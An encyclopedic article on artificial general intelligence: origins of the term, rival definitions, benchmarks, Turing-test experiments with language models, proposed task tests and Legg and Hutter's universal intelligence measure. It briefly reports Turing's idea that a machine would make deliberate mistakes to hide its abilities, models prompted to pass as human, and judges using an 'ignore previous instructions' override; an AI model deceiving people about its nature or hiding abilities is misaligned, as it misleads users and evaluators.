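# Artificial general intelligence: how it is defined, how it is measured, and how it might spread

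## Where the term came from and what a definition has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence (AI) system whose abilities are broad as well as strong. Most people who use the term mean a machine that could do nearly all the mental work a person can do, but they disagree about how much of that work a system must do, and how well, to count as AGI. Musser's September 2026 magazine article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, points out that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. The disagreement matters because several of the largest AI companies have made AGI their goal, and one of them, OpenAI, now suggests that it may be imminent.

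### The basic terms

Most AI programs of the twentieth century were narrow. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel use "narrow AI" for programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess, medical diagnosis or driving. A general system would solve many kinds of problem in many domains, including kinds its makers did not prepare it for.

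A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict the next word of a passage. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, argues that this seemingly narrow skill is special because a program cannot predict text well without picking up grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, so users can ask it for an open-ended range of things. An agent is a system, nowadays usually a language model with tools, that pursues a goal over many steps. For example, it runs a program or opens a web page, reads the result and chooses what to do next.

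Researchers test such systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score means little without a human baseline, the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. The score also depends on the harness, the software that feeds the model inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions during a test. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) compare attributing the harness's contribution to the model with concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together and the model alone would not perform as the deployed system does.

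### The original aim and the retreat from it

Pennachin and Goertzel call AGI "the original focus of the AI field", and many of the projects in their short history aimed to build a whole mind but produced only part of one. The General Problem Solver, an early program, broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules of thumb could handle each one. It solved the Towers of Hanoi and puzzles in which letters stand for digits, but it did not learn. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight", as quoted in Scientific American's 2024 article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* Doug Lenat's Cyc project began in the mid-1980s as an attempt to write down all common-sense knowledge in formal logic. The encoding took so much labour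 that the project drifted from its original purpose and produced a useful database instead.

By the 1990s most researchers were working on single tasks, and the best-known result was Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that "AGI" caught on among colleagues who disliked this narrowing and wanted to return to the old goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research at the time, took the term as an unfair insult to everyone else, since narrow work such as game-playing later helped the whole field advance. The preface of the book that spread the term gives her some support, because it sets AGI apart from "run-of-the-mill" AI research.

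### Two coinages

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper that Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology, the hoped-for construction of machines and materials molecule by molecule. *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) argued that self-replicating factories would destabilise any confrontation between roughly equal powers, and that advanced AI could have the same effect without them. Gubrud reasoned that people limit the scale of industry and military operations more than materials or technology do, because they tire, make mistakes and need some twenty years of education. Software that could stand in for them would only have to be copied.

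His definition follows from that concern. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Such systems need not copy the brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace people in jobs such as managing a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. Apart from the requirement of complexity and speed, the definition concerns what the systems can do compared with human workers. Burnell and colleagues quote it without the words "industrial or military", which makes it look broader than it was.

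Gubrud's paper did not lead to the term's later use. A few years afterwards, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were collecting chapters for a book on ambitious AI projects, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too provocative because, as he said in the MIRI interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), narrow AI is real AI too. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". In his 2011 blog post *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so" and says he learned of Gubrud's paper only years later. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date it to 2001. The book's title combined both names for a time. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) described his chapter as forthcoming in "Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial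 General Intelligence".

Goertzel had also considered "strong AI", the inventor Ray Kurzweil's preferred term. He rejected it partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed rude to the makers of powerful chess programs like Deep Blue, and partly because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. He also had doubts about "general", since every real system will be better at some problems than at others.

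In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) offered a definition that they called loose. An AGI has "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", can solve varied and complex problems in varied contexts, and can learn to solve problems that were unknown to it when it was built. The last condition is the easiest to test, by giving the system a new problem and seeing whether it improves. Self-understanding is much harder to observe from outside. Goertzel and Pennachin deliberately left human beings out of the definition. They rejected the rival label "human-level intelligence" because people's abilities are so uneven across tasks that it is hard to say what the human level would be for a machine of a very different design.

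A machine can therefore meet one definition and fail the other. One that ran factories and planned battles as well as any staff officer, but had no understanding of itself, would meet Gubrud's definition and fail Goertzel and Pennachin's. A self-aware, independent learner that handled many kinds of new problems at the level of a bright child might meet Goertzel and Pennachin's definition but fail Gubrud's, because it could not run a mine.

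### From a research label to a company goal

Legg took the idea into industry in 2010, when he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Its successor, Google DeepMind, still describes AGI as what AI is "ultimately" heading towards. OpenAI put the term into its charter in April 2018, and The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported the charter that month as the company's new mission. The charter defines AGI by performance at "economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* gives the same mission but describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The two conditions differ, because a system could be smarter than most people and still be unable to do most jobs if it had no hands or no permission to act. METR's *AGI*, a short survey of definitions from an organisation that tests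 AI systems, also lists xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek among the firms that have said they mean to build AGI.

AGI is often confused with superintelligence and with machine consciousness. Superintelligence means ability far above the human level. Researchers of Goertzel's generation expected AGI to lead to superintelligence but kept the two ideas separate, and in Musser's account the level of intelligence is a separate dimension from its generality. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general though barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or else ask whether the machine is conscious. Both set a much higher standard than the definitions given by Gubrud or by Goertzel and Pennachin, and Gubrud explicitly said that consciousness was not required.

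"Transformative AI" is defined by its effects on the world. METR describes it as AI that brings social change comparable to the industrial revolution. No laboratory test can establish that a system is transformative, because its effects depend on who uses it, for what, and what the law allows. A narrow system that designed cheap and plentiful energy sources might qualify, while a fully general one that its owner kept out of use would not.

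### The four choices

Anyone deciding whether a system is AGI has to settle which tasks count, which people to compare it with, what conditions to test it under, and how to turn the scores into a yes or no.

Definitions of AGI differ in which tasks they cover. Gubrud's covers industrial and military tasks, and the one in OpenAI's charter covers paid work. METR, for its own purposes, uses non-physical work, including complex projects that last for months. Older descriptions also included physical work, such as Minsky's example of greasing a car. Mitchell explained to Scientific American why this was dropped. Many tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Once it became clear that robots would keep struggling to handle objects, definitions narrowed to cognitive tasks, and then to whatever a person can do at a computer with an Internet connection.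 This made AGI easier to reach without any improvement in the machines. Some definitions don't specify the tasks. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale of AGI levels without stating which tasks to use, or how many of them separate a general system from a narrow one.

A definition also has to settle which people a system is compared with. METR sets the standard at expert level. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because real-world tasks require knowledge and abilities that people usually develop fully only as adults and improve through schooling. The two standards differ most in specialised work. Few adults can read an X-ray, so a system could be better at this than nearly everyone in a general sample and still be worse than every radiologist.

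**Conditions.** Burnell and colleagues say that people and machines should get the same instructions, response format and tools, and that test items should stay private so that no system has been trained on them. Equal tools are hard to arrange because examiners usually restrict what people may use, while AI systems often come with tools built in. Speed also matters, since a system that fixes a fault in a program in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. Repeated runs of one system on the same task can give very different results, so testers have to decide how many attempts to allow. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need vast computing power for the simplest query, which would make computational efficiency part of the definition.

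A definition needs a rule for combining scores from different areas. A tester can average them or require a minimum in every area. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties and rank a system against a sample of people on each. They expect that a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty, which an average can hide, would be unable to do some things that most people can do.

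An invented example shows how much these choices affect whether a system counts as AGI. Suppose testers try a system on five groups of on-screen tasks: writing, mathematics, programming, interpreting images, and learning an unfamiliar job over several weeks. They record its percentile in each group, so 98 means it outscored 98 per cent of the people it is compared with. The starting definition uses all five groups, compares the system with adults who finished secondary school, lets it use its own tools and take unlimited time, and counts it as AGI if its average percentile is at least 50. Each later row of the table changes one of these four choices and keeps the other three.

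| Definition | Percentiles | Result | AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting definition | 98, 97, 95, 80, 30 | Average 80 | Yes |
| Tasks: add five groups of physical work | The same, plus five zeros | Average 40 | No |
| People: compare with those who do each task for a living | 70, 60, 55, 35, 10 | Average 46 | No |
| Conditions: a strict time limit and no outside tools | 85, 40, 45, 50, 20 | Average 48 | No |
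| Rule: require at least 50 in every group | 98, 97, 95, 80, 30 | Lowest score 30 | No |

The system is the same in every row, but the verdict changes easily with the definition because the system's abilities are uneven. It is very strong in writing and mathematics, weak at learning on the job, and has no physical ability. A machine that beat most working professionals in all ten groups, under the time limit and without outside tools, would pass in every row, and the choice of definition would hardly matter.

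## Tests by imitation and by single demonstrations

The oldest proposal for testing a machine's general ability predates the term AGI by almost half a century. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game.

### Turing's imitation game

Turing's imitation game begins with a man, a woman and an interrogator, who sits in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y. The interrogator questions both in writing and has to say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before, so the pass mark was the error rate in the first game rather than a fixed percentage. Most researchers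 now use a simpler version in which a person and a machine both claim to be human and the judge tries to pick the person.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them after five minutes. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that these figures belong to a forecast separate from the rules of the test, though people sometimes quote them as the rules.

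Typed answers hide appearance and voice, and questions can cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". Turing's examples ask for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The imagined witness declines to write the sonnet, then takes thirty seconds over the sum and gets it wrong by a hundred. Later in the paper, Turing explained that a machine built for the game would make deliberate mistakes, because perfect arithmetic would give it away. A good player therefore has to hide some of its abilities. Turing also accepted that a machine might think so differently from a person that it lost the game. He called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that it would not matter if some machine did play well. On this reasoning, a pass counts as evidence of thinking, but a machine that fails may still be able to think.

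### What machines have scored

The Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which programs tried to fool a panel of expert judges, ended in 2020 without ever awarding its grand prize, according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). In 2023, over 1.5 million people played a public online game in which they chatted with one partner for two minutes and guessed whether it was a person. Players whose partner was a language model guessed correctly only 60 per cent of the time. This two-party game is easier for the machine because players can't compare it with a real person. In earlier three-party experiments with older language models, judges identified the machine more than 90 per cent of the time.

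*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used the three-party form. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as judge and four as the human witness. The judge chatted with a person and a machine in two windows on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. The study analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each. The peer-reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), added a longer experiment.

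The researchers gave some models a bare prompt, with background such as recent news and an instruction to convince the judge that the model was human. Others got a persona prompt, which added instructions to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they also tested ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple written rules. The table gives the share of games in which judges chose the machine as the human.

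| System and prompt | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, bare | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, bare | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, bare | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A machine passed if its share was not significantly below 50 per cent, the rate that guessing would produce. This rule is flawed because inattentive judges would also produce a share near 50 per cent. ELIZA's low score largely addresses this concern, since it shows that the judges could tell a weak machine from a person. Judges in both groups chose GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human significantly more often than the real person it was paired with.

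Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new participants and a fixed fifteen minutes per game. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Judges chose GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of games and LLaMa in 56 per cent, so the extra time did not help them identify the language models. They chose ELIZA in 17 per cent.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran an independent test in Finland, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context*. They expected the machine to do worse in Finnish, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. They used ChatGPT 5.2, let the model write its own role prompt and set no time limit, so games lasted from 30 to 100 minutes. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The design helped the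 machine a little by giving it the length of the human's answer. The sample is also small, and by the usual margin of error the result is compatible with judges who are right nearly two times in three. Still, it agrees with the American results, contrary to the researchers' expectation. Other experiments have had different results, including one by Temtsin and colleagues (2025) that Segersven and Henttonen cite.

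### Why passing did not settle the question

The table gives the best reason to doubt that the game measures intelligence. GPT-4.5 won 36 per cent of its games with the bare prompt and 73 per cent with the persona. Its knowledge and reasoning ability were the same in both conditions, yet its score doubled when it was told what sort of person to imitate. Bergen said in *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, from UC San Diego's news service, that the models won by making mistakes as a person would. With the bare prompt, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a far simpler program.

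Jones and Bergen reply that style alone cannot explain the result. Every game sets the machine against a real person, so to pass it has to seem more human than about half of the people it meets, and a few spelling tricks would not achieve that. This is a fair point, but it doesn't establish what the judges were comparing. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Linguistic style was the most common kind of reason they gave for their verdicts. Some of the most accurate verdicts came when judges chose a witness as the human because that witness did not know something. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old.

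The outcome also depends on the judges. Students identified the machines more often than the Prolific participants did, perhaps because they could ask fellow students about campus life. Some judges mistook ELIZA for a person because they thought no AI would be so rude. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Few people tried this, and it is unclear whether the tactic worked or whether better judges chose it. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted accuracy.

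In Finland, judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a human author in 23 exchanges. They were right in two and wrong in fifteen. Their rule was sensible but out of date, since language had been the most reliable clue in older imitation games between people, where outsiders tried to pass as members of a group. A different subject can reverse the result. In an earlier test among rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen describe, a model used the right slang and facts but could not produce convincing answers about fear.

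Turing answered the charge of mimicry by comparing his game to an oral examination, in which a teacher asks follow-up questions to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it by rote. This defence works if judges question the witness in that way, but few did. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, and more exactly how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human. That is the wrong thing to measure for AGI, because a system could do most human work and fail for being too quick and too knowledgeable, or pass as a pleasant stranger and be of no use in any job.

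Making the imitation harder does not remove this difficulty. Wellyanto and colleagues tested whether a machine could pass as a particular person, using a system built from ten years of one author's private messages. The author's acquaintances preferred the system to a friend imitating him in 7 of 10 rounds, and picked the real author over the system in 13 of 20. Neither figure differs reliably from chance. A larger study might show how well machines can copy an individual, but that is a narrower skill than the one Turing wanted to test.

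### Single tasks and the bet on ten

Other tests require a machine to complete a specific task rather than pass as human. In the coffee test, which Scientific American says is often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Most adults can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, but a machine needs a body and has to find the cups. A definition of AGI limited to cognitive tasks would exclude this test. In the robot student test, usually credited to Goertzel, a machine must enrol at a university, take the same classes as other students and earn a degree. A degree takes years and covers many kinds of mental work, though it is possible to drill for exams.

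A longer list comes from a bet that Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of generative AI, made on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they agreed on. It describes four as within reach of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. The table divides the tasks into these three groups, in the order they were listed.

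| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel, including what it implies; write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description |
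| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. A panel acceptable to both men decides, and it may consult anyone and take months. The panel judges whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost, meaning about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. Ten separate systems would not count, though some tailoring to each task is allowed. For the proofs, the system must succeed on all 20 papers, which come from different areas of mathematics. The bet excludes physical tasks.

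The eight-of-ten rule makes the bet harder than it looks, because a system that managed all six ordinary and expert tasks would still need two of the four hardest. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, from the market research firm Forrester, objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The objection is reasonable, since the list compares the machine with a novelist, a lawyer and a Nobel laureate in turn, and hardly any single person could pass. However, Marcus and Brundage claim only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, which can be true even if a system with five successes also counts as AGI.

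In September 2026, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded on any of the ten tasks (quoted in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*). Marcus is a party to the bet, though, and the panel decides the outcome. The proof task may be the one most worth watching. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that OpenAI says Astra put a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, into checkable form. That is only one proof, on the company's own account, and well short of 20 out of 20.

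### Ng's Turing-AGI test

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) proposed keeping Turing's judge, who can ask anything, and dropping the deception. The candidate, a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-call software. The judge designs several days of work for the candidate to do through that computer, without revealing the work beforehand. In Ng's example, the candidate trains as a call-centre operator, then takes calls, receiving feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

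Ng complains that simulated typing errors helped programs in the original game at the Loebner Prize, perhaps more than intelligence did. His version is closer to the older employment test of the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, which also uses human jobs as the standard. Ng's test covers learning on the job as well as existing knowledge, and a machine could pass it without seeming human if its work was good.

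Ng's letter is a proposal that mentions a competition only as a possibility. It does not specify who would judge, how many jobs a machine must pass or how to measure "as well as". As late as September 2026, the AGI Society wrote that no empirical test for AGI was generally accepted.

### Training for the test

Anyone who knows the task in advance can prepare a machine for that task and little else, as happened with Deep Blue and chess. A company that wanted to pass the coffee test could train a robot in thousands of kitchens and end up with one that made coffee anywhere but could not iron a shirt. Preparing for a longer list of tasks takes more work, but a developer can still train a machine for only the tasks on the list. Ng similarly complains that most AI benchmarks fix their questions beforehand, so developers tune their models to them, if only indirectly.

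Defenders of these tests reply that varied tasks, fresh material and expert judges make it much harder to pass with a specialised system. Marcus and Brundage published their tasks three years ahead, but the film, the novel and the game have to be new to the system. The limits on cost and tailoring are meant to exclude a machine built for one task, and the judges may also rule on how general a successful system is. But the cost limit presumably doesn't cover training the underlying model, so a developer could do much of the specialised preparation during training. Ng's test guards against this better by keeping the job itself secret.

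The drawback of both proposals is that they rely on judgement. Two panels could disagree about whether a screenplay is of Oscar calibre, and nobody can repeat a hidden test fairly once its content is known. Expertise alone is not a safeguard, since the Loebner Prize judges were experts. Expertise should help more when judges assess a legal brief or a week of answered calls, because they can check the work itself instead of guessing who did it.

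A pass in one hidden job would still show competence only at that job. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, thinks the "general" in AGI probably means "there will never be a single test". Ng's letter gives no rule for choosing several jobs or combining their results. The bet weighs every task equally, so writing an obituary counts as much as making a Nobel-calibre discovery.

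## Intelligence as average reward across all environments

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposed a mathematical rule for choosing and weighting tasks, which counts every task that a computer could set and gives simpler ones more weight. Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter surveyed some 70 informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

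### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent here is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons. The environment is everything the agent interacts with. At each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent always aims to collect as much reward as possible, and the environment determines what earns it. Legg and Hutter chose rewards because they work without language, as when a trainer teaches a dog a trick by giving it a biscuit for doing the right thing.

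Their example is a game with two coins. The agent guesses how many heads will come up, sees the result and receives a reward if it was right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices this after a number of rounds and changes its guess.

Which of two agents earns more total reward can depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 on every turn. After 100 turns the first has about 90 and the explorer only 36, but after 1,000 turns the explorer is ahead. To avoid choosing a cut-off, Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, however long the interaction lasts. The rewards in such an environment must shrink over time or stop, and how they are spread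 over time determines how much reward an agent loses by starting slowly.

### Why simple environments weigh most

A computer could simulate infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. When asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58.

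The definition uses Kolmogorov complexity, written K, to measure simplicity. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it. A long string of random digits has a high K because the shortest program that prints it is usually about as long as the string itself. K also depends on the reference machine, an idealised computer that in effect fixes the programming language.

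Every extra bit of program halves an environment's weight. An agent's universal intelligence is therefore the sum, over all computable environments, of 2^(−K) times the total reward the agent can expect there:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the expected total reward and Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the score.

A made-up example with two environments shows how the sum works. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first environment and 0.1 in the second, and agent B earns 0.5 and 0.9. On one reference machine, the shortest programs for the two environments are 3 and 5 bits long, which gives the environments weights of 1/8 and 1/32. On another machine, the two lengths could be swapped.

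| Program lengths | Agent A | Agent B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| First environment 3 bits, second 5 bits | 0.9 × 1/8 + 0.1 × 1/32 = 0.116 | 0.5 × 1/8 + 0.9 × 1/32 = 0.091 | A |
| First environment 5 bits, second 3 bits | 0.9 × 1/32 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.041 | 0.5 × 1/32 + 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.128 | B |

A plain average would put B ahead, 0.7 to 0.5, so A's lead in the first row comes entirely from the weights. The weights fall so fast that an environment with a 33-bit program has about a billionth of the weight of one with a 3-bit program. "Simple" here refers to how short the description is, not how hard the task is. An environment full of intricate detail that gives the full reward whatever the agent does would have a high K and still be easy.

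Legg and Hutter argue that the formula puts simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores near the bottom. An agent that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation does better in almost every environment. This agent also outscores Deep Blue, which plays superb chess but would fail in most of the simplest environments. Agents that remember more steps or plan further ahead score higher still. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no real computer could run, scores highest. It considers every environment consistent with what it has seen, weights each by its simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

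The definition can rank two machines, but it sets no score at which a machine becomes AGI. It also has no human baseline, and Legg and Hutter did not know how a person would rank. They suggested that people might not do much better than some learning programs, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

### From a definition to a test

Before this definition appeared, José Hernández-Orallo had based a test, the C-test, on similar mathematics. Insa-Cabrera, Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The anYnt Project Intelligence Test*, place the C-test and universal intelligence in the same line of work. The C-test asks people or machines to complete letter sequences of known complexity. The sequence "a, d, g, j", rated 9 for complexity, continues with m. The sequence "a, a, z, c, y, e, x", rated 12, interleaves two patterns and continues with g. Legg and Hutter objected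 that the examinee only watches a pattern and never has to act on anything.

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) designed an interactive test for any human, animal or machine, at any level of ability and speed. They called it an anytime test because the examiner can stop it at any time and still have a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. A short test needs carefully chosen environments. Each must let good agents score higher than bad ones, respond at once to what the agent does, and be balanced so that the expected scores can be fairly combined. The test shifts towards environments that suit the examinee's level. It also gives complex environments more weight than the 2007 formula does.

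They and their colleagues later tried a simplified interactive test on people. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) reports that people did no better than a simple learning program in environments with three, six or nine states and random links between them. Legg and Veness suspect that such random patterns suit algorithms better than people. That is plausible, but it also means that the choice of environments can remove the human advantage that most people have in mind when they speak of general intelligence.

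Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original formula. They avoided calculating K by generating programs at random, one symbol at a time, and using each finished program as an environment. Short programs come up more often this way, so they count for more in the average. The programs were in BF, a language with eight symbols, and Legg and Veness added a ninth that produces random values. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps to respond to a single action. Rewards ranged from −100 to +100, and they also ran each program with its rewards reversed, so an agent acting at random scored zero on average.

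They tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs at a time. When each trial lasted 100,000 turns, the ranking from worst to best was:

- an agent that acted at random
- one that tracked the average reward of each action and ignored its observations
- three increasingly refined versions of Q-learning, a standard method for learning which action pays best in each situation
- MC-AIXI, a workable approximation of AIXI

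They had expected this order. In shorter trials MC-AIXI fell in the ranking because it learned more slowly than the others. Changing the number of symbols or the layout of the BF tape made little difference to the results.

The experiment shows that the formula can be approximated well enough to rank small learning programs. It is weaker evidence that the ranking measures intelligence, because MC-AIXI was built to imitate the agent that scores highest under the formula. The environments also weren't much like ordinary tasks. Legg and Veness found the shortest programs uninteresting and couldn't make sense of many of those about 30 symbols long.

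### Computability and limited resources

No program can compute K for every environment. Someone who finds a 50-bit program for an environment knows that K is at most 50, but some of the shorter candidates may run for ever, and no general method can identify which ones will eventually stop. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, though nobody can check for every pattern. If they used a fixed list of checks instead, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Similarly, developers can train a machine to do well on a published list of tasks without making it generally intelligent. This is a good defence of the definition, but the exact score of any real system remains unknown.

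The AI researcher Pei Wang raises a different problem. He defines intelligence as adapting to the environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". On that view, AIXI avoids the problem that intelligence exists to solve, because it has unlimited time and memory to consider every possibility. Legg and Hutter call the addition of resource limits "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limits are unavoidable, every real agent already works under them, and that if some new kind of computer removed them, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They accept even a gigantic table of ready-made answers as intelligent if it performs well.

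The rat example is more persuasive about what the word means than about what a test should measure. In the formula, the environment waits for the agent's next action, so a machine that took a year over each move would score as well as one that answered at once. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe included time in two of the four versions of their test. The 2007 formula does penalise slow learning, since an agent that needs many turns to learn which actions are rewarded will miss rewards in the meantime. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) still uses Legg and Hutter's idea as a working definition, with an emphasis on efficient learning taken from the AI researcher François Chollet.

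### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems state that all methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, with each problem given equal weight. Suppose a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to predict the third. If all eight strings are equally likely, the third digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first two are, so every prediction rule is right half the time. Some critics, including Bruce Edmonds, concluded from this that universal intelligence is impossible.

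Legg and Hutter answer that the theorems assume equal weights, which their formula does not use. They are right: if 000 and 111 are more likely than the other strings, a program that repeats the last digit will be right more than half the time. But their measure then depends on the assumption that simple environments deserve more weight, which not everyone accepts. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The number puzzles in intelligence tests are evidence that people regard a preference for simplicity as intelligent, but not that the problems people care about have short programs.

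Specialised knowledge can matter more than a good general method. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) points out that some agents do better than AIXI on Earth because they already know a good deal about it. AIXI would be a poor choice to drive a car because it would have to learn about roads from scratch, although Google's driving software would do worse than AIXI at almost anything else. A measure of usefulness on Earth would have to give more weight to environments that resemble Earth.

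### The choice of reference machine

In the table above, exchanging two program lengths reversed the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter knew this could happen. Changing the reference machine changes K by at most the length of a program that translates one machine's language into the other's, and they expected that length to be small for reasonable machines. But K is an exponent in the formula, so a 20-bit translator could change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

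The problem was worse than they had expected. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that, with a suitable choice of machine, AIXI can score as close as one likes to the minimum, and any computable agent can score as close as one likes to the maximum. To favour a particular agent, someone could choose a machine that assigns the shortest program to an environment that gives reward only for doing exactly what that agent does. Scores under the original definition, which Hutter had helped to write, are therefore relative to the machine.

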